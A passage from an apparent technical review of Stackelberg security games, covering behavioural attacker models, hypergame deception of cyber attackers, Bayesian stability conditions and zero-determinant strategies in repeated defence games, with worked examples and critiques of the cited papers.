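where penalties are negative numbers. They estimated these weights from the choices of 33 people in ten games. Ten percentage points of extra coverage deter an attacker as much as a reduction of about 2.7 points in the reward. In a separate test on 100 sets of payoffs, the model's predictions fitted people's choices in 51% of cases, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

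Nguyen and colleagues then compared allocations based on this subjective-utility model with those from MATCH. Altogether, 547 people played 11,102 games. The table shows how many times, across 22 sets of payoffs, each method had a statistically significant advantage.

| Participants | Targets, guards | Subjective utility better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 8, 3 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
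| Intelligence experts | 8, 3 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, original weights | 24, 9 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, new weights | 24, 9 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

When the researchers gave MATCH the same subjective utilities and a carefully chosen β, the advantage in the eight-target games shrank to five against three. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from describing people's preferences more accurately, which can help either method.

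The experts were 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They were somewhat closer to perfect rationality than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. Even so, the subjective-utility allocation gave the defender a higher average payoff than the SSE allocation for all 22 sets of payoffs, and the difference was significant for 19. This makes it less likely that the earlier results only reflected careless online workers, though the experts were playing a game for small stakes rather than planning a real attack.

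The running example shows how much the choice of model can matter. The last two columns give the best coverage against each kind of attacker and the defender's resulting payoff.

| Attacker | Attacks on A, B and C under SSE coverage | Payoff from SSE coverage | Best coverage | Payoff from best coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, ties broken for the defender | 0%, 100%, 0% | −2.85 | (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) | −2.85 |
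| Quantal response, λ = 0.55 | 33%, 33%, 33% | −4.45 | (0.53, 0.26, 0.21) | −4.17 |
| Subjective utility | 6%, 15%, 79% | −6.24 | (0.46, 0.24, 0.30) | −4.20 |

The subjective-utility attacker favours C, where the defender loses most, because it is almost unprotected. The percentages are only illustrative because the weights come from games with eight targets. But both behavioural models put at least twice as much coverage on C as the SSE does, and so does MATCH, which gives about (0.49, 0.25, 0.26) when β = 1.

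Participants in these experiments played against fixed probabilities. In 2015, Kar, Fang and colleagues argued in *A Game of Thrones* that the existing behavioural models had serious weaknesses when the same attacker and defender meet repeatedly.

### Up to a thousand targets

*Allocating Limited Resources to Protect a Massive Number of Targets* (Liu, Di and colleagues, 2019) applied quantal response to data centres, where a cloud provider may have to protect thousands of virtual machines. Its model also lets the resources needed vary by target. Protecting target i uses C_i units, so the resource limit applies to the sum of x_i C_i rather than the sum of the coverage probabilities x_i. For example, a protection service might need ten gigabytes of storage on one machine and two on another.

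The defender pays C_i whether or not an attack comes. If an attack on target i has probability y_i, and protection detects it with probability α, protecting the target is worth

α y_i (P_i + R_i) − C_i,

where R_i is what a successful attack would cost the defender, and P_i is what the defender gains by catching the attacker. Protection is therefore wasted on targets that are unlikely to be attacked, and the defender may prefer to leave part of its budget unspent. In practice the calculation is harder, because a change in coverage also changes the attack probabilities. Liu and colleagues search for a good allocation with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. They run it ten times and keep the best result.

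In simulations with 10 to 1,000 targets, they compared this quantal-response allocation with equal shares, random shares, full protection for as many targets as the budget allows, and full protection for every target regardless of the budget. With fewer than 120 targets, protecting every target gave the defender the highest payoff. Above 120, the quantal-response allocation was best, and above 312, protecting every target was worst because of its cost.

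These comparisons are a weak test, because none of the four alternatives takes the attacker's preferences into account and the simulated attacker behaved exactly as the model assumes. The value of λ becomes more important as the number of targets grows. Suppose one target is worth 5 points more to the attacker than all the others, which are equally attractive. With λ = 0.55, the attacker chooses it 69% of the time among eight targets, but only 1.5% of the time among 1,000. A λ fitted to small games may therefore describe an attacker in a large network as almost random. Nguyen and colleagues found that they needed to re-estimate their weights when they went from eight targets to 24.

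### Playing different games

An attacker may also choose carefully but be wrong about the payoffs. Suppose the defender disguises server C to make its data seem less interesting. The attacker believes that C is worth 1 uncovered and −4 covered, when the true values are 3 and −2. If the defender knows this, it can use the coverage calculated earlier for a less attractive C, (0.6, 0.4, 0). The attacker then strikes B, and the defender gets −2.4 instead of −2.85. The attacker gets 2 from B, although attacking the unprotected C would have given it 3.

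A hypergame, a model Peter Bennett introduced in the 1970s, describes such a situation as several games, one for each player's view of it. In a first-level hypergame, the players see different games without realising it, while in a second-level hypergame at least one player knows that their views differ. The example with the disguised server is a second-level hypergame, because the defender knows what the attacker wrongly believes.

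Cheng, Chen and Hong (2021), in *Single-Leader-Multiple-Followers Stackelberg Security Game with Hypergame Framework*, study one defender and several attackers, each with its own preferences and resources. They distinguish misperception, in which the attackers' mistaken view is an accident that the defender can't influence, from deception, in which the defender chooses what the attackers believe. For example, the defender can change how a machine responds to network probes so that it appears to run different services. Unlike hiding protection units, this changes what the attacker thinks the targets are worth.

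A mistaken belief may not last. If the defender disguised C but still protected it 10% of the time, the attacker might wonder why anyone would guard a server that nobody wants to attack. With coverage of (0.6, 0.4, 0), the defender does exactly what the attacker expects, given the attacker's mistaken view of the game. Cheng and colleagues call this cognitive stability, meaning that neither player sees anything that would make them doubt their own view.

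They test for stability with the hyper Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response in that player's own view of the game, so no player has a reason to change its strategy or its beliefs. They show that deception is stable if the defender can lure every attacker to the target where a covered attack is best for the defender. In the running example this is B, where the defender gains 3. If attackers would strike a decoy even when it was always guarded, the defender could keep all its protection there.

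Cheng and colleagues also calculate how large a misperception can be before it affects the attackers' true payoffs. The tolerance is larger when there is a wide gap between the best targets and the next best, and smaller when errors strongly affect perceived payoffs. In a simulation of six forms of terrorist attack on five US cities, the formula guaranteed that an error of up to 0.045 in the attackers' estimate would leave their payoffs unchanged, and the payoffs actually stayed the same for errors of up to 0.075.

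This guarantee is less useful to the defender. Under the optimal coverage in the running example, the smallest overestimate of C's value makes the attacker choose C over B. The attacker's true payoff is still 2.5, so the attacker loses nothing by the error, but the defender's payoff falls from −2.85 to −7.1.

### Attackers with different beliefs

Zhang and colleagues combine hypergames with uncertainty about the attacker. The defender divides a budget R_d among K targets, and the attacker divides a budget R_a. The attacker doesn't know the system's true configuration and belongs to one of several types, each valuing the targets in its own way. Type θ occurs with probability P(θ). The defender knows the true configuration and these probabilities, but not the attacker's type.

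The attacker sees the defender's coverage x, and each type chooses an attack y(θ) that is best according to its own payoffs. In a Bayesian strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender commits to the coverage that maximises

Σ_θ P(θ) U_d(x, y(θ)),

and ties are broken in its favour. The attacker believes that the defender shares its uncertain view of the system, while the defender knows better.

Zhang and colleagues ask when this committed coverage is also stable in both players' eyes. Their test is the hyper Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which has two requirements:

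- the defender's coverage maximises the sum above when it takes the attack of every type as given;
- each type's attack is a best response to that coverage according to the type's own payoffs.

In the committed equilibrium, the defender accounts for how attackers will react to its coverage. In the hyper Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the defender treats attacks as fixed, as it would if attackers couldn't see the coverage.

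In the three-server example, suppose a share p of attackers knows the true value of C, and the rest are fooled by the disguise and think it is worth 1 if uncovered and −4 if covered. The defender has one protection unit.

A defender who commits first can use coverage probabilities of (0.55, 0.35, 0.10). Informed attackers are then indifferent between the three servers, and fooled attackers are indifferent between A and B. If ties break in the defender's favour, everyone strikes B and the defender gets −2.85. The defender can also leave C uncovered and use (0.6, 0.4, 0). Informed attackers then strike C, which gives the defender −8, and fooled attackers strike B, which gives −2.4. Leaving C uncovered is better for the defender only if fewer than about 8% of attackers are informed.

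If the defender takes the attacks as given, it will protect C only if C receives enough of them. As in the earlier Nash equilibrium, coverage of (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) is a best response only when C receives 4/11 of all attacks. Fooled attackers never strike C, so at least 4/11 of attackers, or about 36%, must be informed. Below that share, the stable coverage is (0.6, 0.4, 0).

### The linear condition

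Computing both equilibria and comparing them takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues propose a quicker test that needs only the committed equilibrium. Let y be the attacks in that equilibrium. The test looks for other attacks y′ and a positive number μ such that, for every target k,

Σ_θ P(θ) [ΔU_a(θ, k) / ΔU_d(k)] y′_k(θ) = μ Σ_θ P(θ) y_k(θ).

No type may use a target in y′ that it doesn't use in y. ΔU_a(θ, k) is the payoff swing at target k for type θ, and ΔU_d(k) is the defender's. These equations are linear in the unknowns, so a computer can quickly check whether a solution exists. If it does, then by the main theorem the committed equilibrium is also a hyper Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

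The condition extends the rescaling of attack probabilities that Korzhyk and colleagues used for a single attacker.

When each type strikes a single target, the attacks y′ must equal y, so a solution exists only if the ratio ΔU_a/ΔU_d, averaged over the types that strike a target, is the same for every attacked target. If all types strike the same target, a solution always exists because there is only one average.

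Zhang and colleagues work out three special cases. If all types are equally likely, their probabilities cancel out, and the condition matches the one Cheng, Chen and Hong use for several attackers. With two types and budgets of 1, the condition can be tested by checking the rank of a matrix. With only one type, the condition always holds.

They tested the theorem on 100 random games for each setting, with five to ten types and five to ten targets. The committed equilibrium was stable whenever the condition held, and the condition held in at least 75% of the games where the equilibrium was stable. Cheng, Chen and Hong had earlier reported similar figures for misperception, 100% and over 85%. For deception, with 30 games per setting, they found 100% and over 60%.

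### Where the condition fails

Despite these results, the theorem as stated fails for some games, even with one attacker type. In the running example, the attacker strikes B with certainty in the committed equilibrium, but a defender who took that attack as given would put all its protection on B. A weaker claim holds for a single type: the committed coverage belongs to some equilibrium of this kind, in which the attacker may mix differently between targets it values equally.

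With several types, the weaker claim can fail too, as the example with informed and fooled attackers shows.

| Share of informed attackers | Committed coverage | Stable coverage | Does the linear condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8% | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | No |
| 8% to 36% | (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | Yes |
| Above 36% | (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) | (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) | Yes |

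In the middle row, the condition holds because both types strike B, but the committed coverage isn't stable. Suppose 20% of attackers are informed. If they can see that C is protected, the protection is valuable because it keeps them away. If they can't, at most 20% of attacks could fall on C, and the defender would do better to move that protection to A and B. Some protection is therefore worthwhile only as a visible deterrent, a problem Korzhyk and colleagues also found with an attacker who strikes two targets at once.

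Cheng, Chen and Hong's proof for several attackers relies on the committed coverage minimising the attackers' combined payoff, which it does not do in this example. With 20% informed attackers, the committed coverage gives attackers 2.5 on average by their own estimates, while coverage of (0.6, 0.4, 0) gives them only 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The theorem therefore also fails if, for instance, the informed attacker has one unit of effort and the fooled attacker has four.

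The condition can still be used as a quick first check, and the simulations suggest that it is often right. But a defender who isn't sure that attackers can see its coverage should also check directly that the coverage is a best response to some mixture of attacks that the attackers would be willing to make.

### Misjudging the mix of attackers

The defender may also have the wrong probabilities for the attacker types, because its records are out of date or an adversary has tampered with them. Suppose it believes the probabilities are P′ when they are really P. Zhang and colleagues call a stable coverage robust if it would still be stable under P′. The defender then chooses the same coverage despite its mistake, and the attacker sees nothing unexpected. They prove in their second theorem that the coverage is robust whenever the total error, Σ_θ |P′(θ) − P(θ)|, is less than some positive number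 ε.

In the example, the coverage (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) remains stable as long as the defender believes that at least 4/11 of attackers are informed. If the true share is 50%, the defender can underestimate it by almost 14 percentage points without changing its coverage. If the true share is 37%, underestimating it by one percentage point makes the defender stop protecting C. The theorem describes ε as depending on the players' payoffs, but the example shows that it also depends on how close the true probabilities are to such a threshold.

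A simulation by Zhang and colleagues shows the same pattern. They model a cloud administrator who faces a hacker of one of three types, and plot the administrator's stable coverage for every mix of types. The plot divides into regions, and coverage is constant within each one. Most mixes lie well inside a region, where a small error about the mix does not change the coverage, but near a boundary it can.

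### What a larger budget does in this model

In the model of Zhang and colleagues, R_d − x_k takes the place of the unprotected share 1 − x_k, so the defender's payoff is

U_d = Σ_k y_k [x_k Uc_d(k) + (R_d − x_k) Uu_d(k)].

Taking R_d outside the sum gives

U_d = R_d × Σ_k y_k [(x_k/R_d) Uc_d(k) + (1 − x_k/R_d) Uu_d(k)].

The sum is the payoff in a game with one protection unit and coverage x_k/R_d. These shares add up to 1 whatever the budget, and the attacker's payoff can be rewritten in the same way. The budget R_d therefore multiplies both players' payoffs but doesn't change which shares are best or which targets the attacker prefers.

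For the three servers, doubling the budget in the rescaled model doubles the optimal allocation from (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) to (1.1, 0.7, 0.2), and the defender's payoff from −2.85 to −5.7. With two real protection units, the optimal coverage is (0.8, 0.6, 0.6) and the payoff is −0.4, so the second unit would actually prevent most of the defender's loss.

The formula measures protection as a share of the whole budget. If R_d is 2 and the defender keeps one unit on server A at all times, the formula still treats A as half unprotected, and full protection would require both units. The allocation x_k can't be read as a probability either, because the model doesn't limit it to 1 and so allows values such as 1.1.

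The attacker's budget R_a also multiplies both players' payoffs. A natural interpretation is that an attacker with twice the resources makes twice as many attacks, each with the same expected result.

Cheng, Chen and Hong use the same formula for the defender's budget. Both papers draw this budget at random in their stability tests, from 5 to 10 in the deception test and from 1 to 5 in the others. Because the budget only rescales the payoffs, these are all tests of the one-unit game. The tolerance for misperception doesn't depend on the budget, because the budget multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the tolerance formula.

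The coverage x_k can be read as a probability only when R_d = 1. For a defender with several identical units, the unprotected share should remain 1 − x_k.

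## Repeated play and zero-determinant strategies, 2012 to 2026

A defender and a persistent attacker may face each other every day, and each can react to what happened the day before. The defender might return to a server the attacker just struck, and the attacker might avoid the server where it was last caught. In a repeated security game, the defender guards one of K targets each round and the attacker strikes one, with the usual four payoffs per target. Both then learn what the other did. Each player tries to maximise its long-run average payoff.

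A player with a memory-one strategy chooses each action based only on the previous round's outcome. With K targets there are K² outcomes, one for each pair of guarded and attacked targets. The strategy assigns a probability to each of the K targets after each outcome, so it consists of K³ numbers. Fixed coverage probabilities are the special case in which the defender ignores the last outcome.

William Press and Freeman Dyson proved in 2012 that an attacker with a longer memory gains no advantage over a memory-one defender. *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) summarises this result by saying that the player with the shortest memory sets the rules of the game.

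### Forcing a relation between two payoffs

The same 2012 paper became famous for another result about the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a common version of that game, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Press and Dyson showed that one player can use a memory-one strategy to force a linear relation between the two long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called these strategies zero-determinant (ZD) because the proof writes the payoffs as ratios of determinants and the strategy makes one of the determinants zero. *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (2015) points out that the important feature is the enforced relation, not the determinant.

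The simplest zero-determinant strategy is the equalizer, which fixes the opponent's average payoff. Cooperating gives the opponent 3 or 5 and defecting gives it 0 or 1, so a player can hold that average at any level from 1 to 3 by choosing how to react to each outcome. Extortion strategies ensure that the player gains more than the opponent from any improvement, while generous strategies let the opponent gain more.

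The mechanism is easier to see without determinants. Suppose the defender wants the average payoffs u_d and u_a to satisfy

α u_d + β u_a + γ = 0.

Let f be the value of the left-hand side in a single round. The defender gives each target k a score φ_k. After each round, it picks the next target at random, with probabilities that make the expected change in score equal to f. The scores are bounded, so their average change over a long run is zero. The average of f must therefore also be zero, which is the relation the defender wanted.

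Suppose the running example has only servers A and B, and the defender wants u_d + u_a = −0.5. Then f = u_d + u_a + 0.5. Scores of 0 for A and 2.5 for B give the following rule.

| Defender guarded | Attacker struck | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff | f | Chance of guarding A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A | B | −6 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | A | −10 | 8 | −1.5 | 0.6 |
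| B | B | 3 | −4 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

If the attacker always strikes A, the defender ends up covering A 75% of the time, and the average payoffs are −1 for the defender and 0.5 for the attacker. If the attacker always strikes B, the defender ends up covering A half the time, and the average payoffs are −1.5 and 1. In both cases, the two averages add up to −0.5.

The rule fixes the sum of the payoffs but not how the players share it. After guarding A, the defender stays there with probability 0.8, and an attacker who knows this will strike B. The attacker's best memory-one response earns it about 4.08 per round and leaves the defender with −4.58. If the defender instead ignored the past and guarded A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 in every round, it would average −2.4, with ties broken in its favour.

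### Which relations are possible

Ueda (2022), in *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, gives a general test. A player can enforce a relation if and only if f isn't zero in every outcome and the player has one action that always makes f zero or less, and another that always makes f zero or more, whatever the others do. The first action has the highest score, because the score can only fall or stay the same after it, and the second has the lowest.

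In the two-server example, guarding B always makes f negative and guarding A always makes it positive, so the relation passes the test. An equalizer fails it because guarding A gives the attacker −2 or 6 and guarding B gives it 8 or −4, so neither action keeps the attacker's payoff on one side of a chosen level.

This failure isn't special to the example. Protecting a target changes f there by

α ΔU_d(k) − β ΔU_a(k).

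By Ueda's test, protection must not raise f at the target with the highest score or lower it at the target with the lowest. Under the usual sign assumptions, both payoff swings are positive, so when α and β have opposite signs, or one of them is zero, protection moves f in the same direction at every target and the relation fails the test. The defender can therefore enforce only relations in which α and β have the same sign, so that a higher average payoff for the attacker means a lower one for the defender. It can't use a ZD strategy to fix either player's payoff or to make the attacker's interests match its own.

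### Early uses in moving target defense

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020) applied these strategies to connected devices in *Moving Target Defense for Internet of Things Based on the Zero-Determinant Theory*. In later papers, Cheng and co-authors describe this work as using equalizers in a system with several services and letting the defender set its own payoff. In the coverage model, the defender could set its own payoff only if there were at least one target that it gained nothing by protecting.

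*Zero-determinant strategy in stochastic Stackelberg asymmetric security game* (Cheng, Chen and Hong, 2023) analyses a game with two targets and an attacker that isn't fully rational. In each round the attacker plays a best response with probability λ. Otherwise it follows a stubborn strategy, in which once it has struck target 1, it keeps striking that target. An attacker might be stubborn because it can't observe the defence well or lacks the resources to look for other targets.

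In this model, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) is the best memory-one strategy the defender can commit to against a fully rational attacker, so no ZD strategy does better. Cheng, Chen and Hong show that a ZD strategy can match it if the attacker earns at least as much from target 1 when it is guarded as when it isn't. Otherwise, they bound the defender's loss by the difference between the SSE payoff and the defender's payoff when the attacker hits target 2 while it is unguarded.

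Against a stubborn attacker, they recommend the ZD strategy whose line passes through both payoff pairs that can occur when the defender guards target 1. Since f is zero after either outcome, the defender never leaves target 1 once it gets there. This is sensible against an attacker who always strikes target 1, but the defence no longer moves.

In the two-server example, a defender who always guards A gets 2 when the attacker stubbornly strikes A and −6 when the attacker responds by striking B. Always guarding A beats fixed coverage of (0.6, 0.4) if the attacker plays a best response less than about 57% of the time. In a test by Cheng and colleagues with other payoffs, the ZD strategy always did better than the SSE strategy when λ was below 0.21 and always did worse when λ was above 0.78.

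They also tested attackers who had to learn the defence from past rounds. One method was fictitious play, in which a player responds to how often the other has chosen each action, and another was Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. The ZD strategy again did better when λ was 0.1 or 0.2, and slightly worse when it was 0.8 or 0.9.

The theory covers more than two targets only if they fall into two groups with identical payoffs within each group. Cheng, Chen and Hong called the general case an open problem. Later in 2023, *Equalizer zero-determinant strategy in discounted repeated Stackelberg asymmetric game* gave future rounds less weight and added a second attacker, but still had only two targets.

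### The 2026 model with many targets

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues studied the general case, looking for a strategy that protects nearly as well as the SSE of the repeated game but takes far less time to compute.

For a proposed relation, let f_c(k) be the value of f when the attacker strikes target k while it is covered, and f_u(k) the value when it is uncovered:

f_c(k) = α Uc_d(k) + β Uc_a(k) + γ

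f_u(k) = α Uu_d(k) + β Uu_a(k) + γ

Their first theorem states that a ZD strategy can enforce the relation if and only if there are scores φ_1, …, φ_K, none negative and with φ_K = 0, such that for every target k

- −φ_k ≤ f_c(k) ≤ φ_max − φ_k
- −(lowest score among the other targets) ≤ f_u(k) ≤ φ_max − (highest score among the other targets).

The first line applies when the defender was guarding k. Its score was then φ_k, which can fall no lower than zero and rise no higher than the highest score, φ_max. The second line applies when the defender was guarding another target, and must hold for every such target.

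The second theorem is that no ZD strategy can give the defender more than the SSE does against a best-responding attacker. This follows from the definitions, because every ZD strategy is a memory-one strategy and the SSE uses the defender's best memory-one strategy.

The defender still has to choose α, β and γ. Cheng and colleagues propose two programs:

- The program for an "ideal" strategy looks for a relation that gives the defender as much as the SSE. It has K + 4 linear conditions, including α ≤ 0 ≤ β, so that whatever raises the attacker's average also raises the defender's.
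- The program for an "optimal" strategy is for games without an ideal one. It searches all enforceable relations, and all payoff pairs that are averages of the game's possible outcomes, for the pair that satisfies the relation and is best for the defender.

Their algorithm tries the ideal program first, and tries the other if the first has no solution. It calculates the scores from explicit formulas, starting with zero for target K and giving target 1 the highest. It then works through the targets from K − 1 to 1, calculating the probability of guarding each one after every possible outcome and replacing negative values with zero, and assigns the remaining probability to target K.

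### Why five targets are usually too many

The existence condition is much stricter than it looks. Consider a target k that has neither the highest nor the lowest score. The other targets then include one with score zero and one with score φ_max, so the second line of the condition becomes

0 ≤ f_u(k) ≤ 0.

The uncovered payoff pair of that target, (Uu_d(k), Uu_a(k)), must therefore lie on the enforced line. If the defender was guarding the highest-scoring target, the score can't rise, and if it was guarding the lowest-scoring one, the score can't fall. An uncovered attack on k gives the same payoffs wherever the protection is, so f is the same in both cases and must be zero.

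This applies to all targets but two.

| Targets | Uncovered pairs that must lie on the line | What this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | A range of lines, if the other conditions hold |
| 3 | 1 | Lines through one of the three pairs |
| 4 | 2 | At most one line for each choice of two pairs |
| 5 | 3 | Nothing, unless three pairs happen to line up |
| 15 | 13 | Nothing, unless 13 pairs happen to line up |

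Even in the three-server example, only a narrow range of lines satisfies the full condition. They all pass through A's uncovered pair, (−10, 8), and have the form u_d + t u_a = 8t − 10, with t between about 1.083 and 1.1. If a game has five or more targets and no three uncovered pairs lie on a line, the only solution is α = β = γ = 0, which places no constraint on the payoffs.

Cheng and colleagues build these equations into their set of feasible lines, but they don't discuss how few games satisfy them. Ueda's test leads to the same equations independently.

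### Problems with the two programs

The all-zero solution also satisfies every condition of the ideal program as printed. The algorithm would therefore always find an "ideal" relation and never reach the second program. With all three parameters at zero, the formulas make every score zero, so the next step, which divides by those scores, would divide by zero.

In ordinary security games, the ideal program still fails when the all-zero solution is excluded. Its conditions f_c(K) ≥ 0 and f_u(K) ≤ 0 require that protecting target K not lower f. But when α ≤ 0 ≤ β and the two are not both zero, protection lowers f at every target where it helps the defender and hurts the attacker. A genuine ideal strategy of this kind therefore requires a target where protection doesn't hurt the attacker.

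A different problem with the optimal program is that none of its conditions requires the attacker to play a best response. For servers A and B, it can choose the relation u_d + u_a = −1 and the payoff pair (3, −4), which would mean that the attacker strikes B forever while the defender guards it. The proof assumes that some best response of the attacker produces the chosen pair. No best response produces this pair, because an attacker who strikes each server half the time gets 2 on average whatever the defender does. The defender can therefore get at most −3 under this relation.

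It may get much less. Ueda's construction enforces the relation with a simple rule:

- After guarding A, the defender moves to B.
- After guarding B, it moves to A if the attacker struck A and stays on B if the attacker struck B.

An attacker who knows the rule always knows which target the defender will guard, so it can strike A while the defender guards B, then B while the defender guards A. The attacker averages 7 and the defender −8, although the program calculated a payoff of 3 for the defender.

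There appears to be no revision of the paper or published reply to it as of early December 2026.

### Counting the computation

Cheng and colleagues report that their algorithm runs in O(K³) time for K targets, and that finding the SSE of the repeated game takes O(2^(K³)) time in the worst case. Their program for the SSE has a binary variable for each combination of the target guarded last round, the target attacked last round and the target attacked next. This gives K³ binary variables, or 3,375 for 15 targets.

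The larger figure counts every way of setting these variables separately. But the attacker picks exactly one target after each of the K² outcomes, so only K^(K²) combinations are possible. For 15 targets this reduces the count from about 10¹⁰¹⁶ to about 10²⁶⁵, which is still far too many to check one by one.

Neither count proves that the repeated problem itself is hard, though it may well be. Cheng and colleagues argue that it is hard because mixed-integer programs are NP-hard in general and finding Nash equilibria in general stochastic games is also believed to be hard, but neither reason is sufficient. An easy problem can also be written as a mixed-integer program. The one-shot security game has such a formulation, ERASER, yet ORIGAMI solves the game by little more than sorting the targets. Hardness for Nash equilibria doesn't automatically carry over to Stackelberg strategies either,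 since in ordinary two-player games a Stackelberg strategy is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium.

Cheng and colleagues timed both methods on random games with 2 to 15 targets, averaging over 50 games for each setting. Computing the SSE took substantially longer than running the ZD algorithm throughout this range, and its time grew much faster in a further comparison with more targets. These measurements support the claim about speed, but payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range almost never line up in the way a non-trivial ZD relation requires. For five or more targets, the algorithm was therefore quickly processing games with no such relation to enforce.

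### Devices and migration costs

The timing games came from a model of K connected devices with a single protection service. The defender gains S if it protects the device under attack, and moving the service from device i to device k costs it Y_ik. The attacker gains R if its attack succeeds, and attacking device k costs it C_k either way. The payoffs below use Ȳ_k, the average of Y_ik over all K possible previous locations i.

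| | Device k covered | Device k uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | S − Ȳ_k | −Ȳ_k |
| Attacker | −C_k | R − C_k |

Cheng and colleagues varied the migration costs and used three patterns of attack costs. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium strategy served the defender at least as well as the zero-determinant strategy in every setting, but the gap was always small and in some settings zero.

Enforcement can't explain these results, because this model leaves no useful line even with two devices. Protection changes f by the same amount, αS − βR, at every device. The existence condition requires this change to be zero or less at one device and zero or more at another, so it must be exactly zero. It follows that f has to be zero in every outcome, which is possible only if

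R Ȳ_k + S C_k

is the same for all devices. In that case R u_d + S u_a is constant however the two sides play, and any strategy "enforces" the relation. With other costs, only the all-zero solution remains. Either way, the small gap says something about the strategy that the code produced, but nothing about the value of controlling payoffs.

The migration costs are also unrealistic, because the model averages them over the service's possible previous locations. Suppose there are three devices, every move costs 3 and staying put costs nothing. The average is then 2 for each device, so the defender's cost in the model is 2 per round whether the service moves every time or never. The actual cost depends on where the service was, as in the earlier models of switching between configurations. A memory-one strategy already keeps track of the previous location, so the averaging discards information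 that the defender has.

The model also bases the moving cost on the device that the attacker strikes. If the service stays on device 1 and the attacker strikes device 2, the defender incurs the average cost of moving to device 2, although nothing has moved there. The 2023 paper used the same kind of averaging, which it credited to Wang and colleagues, but based the cost on the target that the defender guards.

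### Workers who change type

The second experiment replaces the defender with a company that pays people for tasks such as labelling images. In each round, the company verifies one of K tasks, which corresponds to protecting a target, and a worker chooses one to work on. An honest worker earns a reward only if they work on the verified task, while a malicious worker can gain by secretly putting their effort elsewhere.

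The worker switched between honest and malicious behaviour every 50, 20 or 10 rounds. When it started honest, the company's average payoff fluctuated less under the ZD strategy than under the SSE strategy. When it started malicious, the ZD strategy gave the company a higher average. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the relation that the ZD strategy enforces whatever the other player does.

Such relations do exist for honest workers. All unverified tasks give the same pair of payoffs, so any line through that point contains every uncovered pair. But the company and an honest worker want the same thing. The company could get its best possible payoff by always verifying its most valuable task, because the worker would then choose that task.

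Malicious workers are the harder case. If there are at least four tasks and each offers a different gain from diverting effort, the only line through the required pairs fixes the company's payoff at its loss from an unverified task. This line fails the existence condition because verification always gives the company a higher payoff.

The comparison with the SSE is also uneven, because that strategy assumes an opponent with fixed payoffs. A fairer baseline would account for both types, as the Bayesian Stackelberg program does for web applications. The effect of the starting type also suggests that the simulations were short, because when equal periods of honest and malicious behaviour alternate, their order should not affect the long-run average.

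### The same coverage every round

A simpler alternative is to calculate the one-shot optimum and use it in every round, with a new random draw each time. Cheng and colleagues don't compare their strategy with this one, and both experiments test it only against the SSE of the repeated game. They dismiss the one-shot problem as computationally demanding too, because its mixed-integer program grows quickly, but faster methods have existed since 2009.

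Past draws don't help the attacker predict the next one, so it can do no better than strike the best target each time. The defender therefore expects its one-shot SSE payoff in every round, subject to the usual tie-breaking rule. The defender's SSE payoff in the repeated game may be higher. It can't be lower, because fixed coverage is one of the strategies available.

For servers A and B, a strategy with memory can improve only slightly on fixed coverage, which gives the defender −2.4. The attacker can guarantee itself 2, and the two payoffs never add up to more than 0, so no strategy, however much memory it uses, can give the defender more than −2 against a best-responding attacker.

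Fixed coverage can also control payoffs. *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (2019) found that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who ignore the past and mix with fixed probabilities also enforce a linear relation between payoffs. Coverage of (0.6, 0.4) does the same for servers A and B. It makes each server worth 2 to the attacker, which holds the attacker's average payoff at exactly 2. No ZD strategy in the narrower sense can do this here.

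This also works with many targets. Suppose there are five devices, a successful attack earns 10, and attacks on the devices cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The coverage formula gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the attacker averages 5 per round however it chooses its targets. If the average migration cost is the same for every device, no ZD strategy can enforce any non-trivial relation in this game.

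## When a successful attack removes a target, 2024 to 2026

In the repeated games with zero-determinant strategies, a server that an attacker breaks into today is back tomorrow with the same four payoffs. The one-shot model ends after a single attack, so a defender who reuses its coverage every day makes the same assumption. In practice, malware may wipe a server, or the organisation may take a compromised machine offline permanently, which leaves fewer targets to attack and defend.

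This makes the order of attacks important, though order can also matter for other reasons. *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) gives an example with two targets and one guard, who can reach either target from the other before an attack there succeeds. If the attacker strikes both at once, the guard can save both. If the attacker strikes one, waits for the guard to set off and then strikes the other, the guard loses one.

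In Li and colleagues' Markov Stackelberg game, the defender alone chooses the system's configuration for the next period. When successful attacks destroy targets, the attacker's choice also affects the next period, so both players have to plan ahead.

### Two one-shot forerunners

The attrition model grew out of a small military game. In *Vulnerability and Defence* (2024), by Azhar Iqbal, Ishan Honhaga and colleagues, a defender divides five protective resources among four tanks, and drones attack one tank after seeing the division. Each tank has the usual four payoffs. A tank's coverage is the average of the probabilities that each resource protects it, so the four coverage probabilities sum to 1. A tank that is always guarded by one resource and never by the others therefore has a coverage of only one-fifth.

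The game ends after one attack, so losing a tank cannot affect a later round. The paper's worked example contains an arithmetic error. The first recommended coverage, about (0.063, 0.216, 0, 0.230), adds up to only 0.51 because a coefficient that should be 2.545 is given as 10.272. The paper gives the defender's payoff from an attack on the third tank as 0.371, but that tank has zero coverage, and losing it unprotected would give the defender −6.

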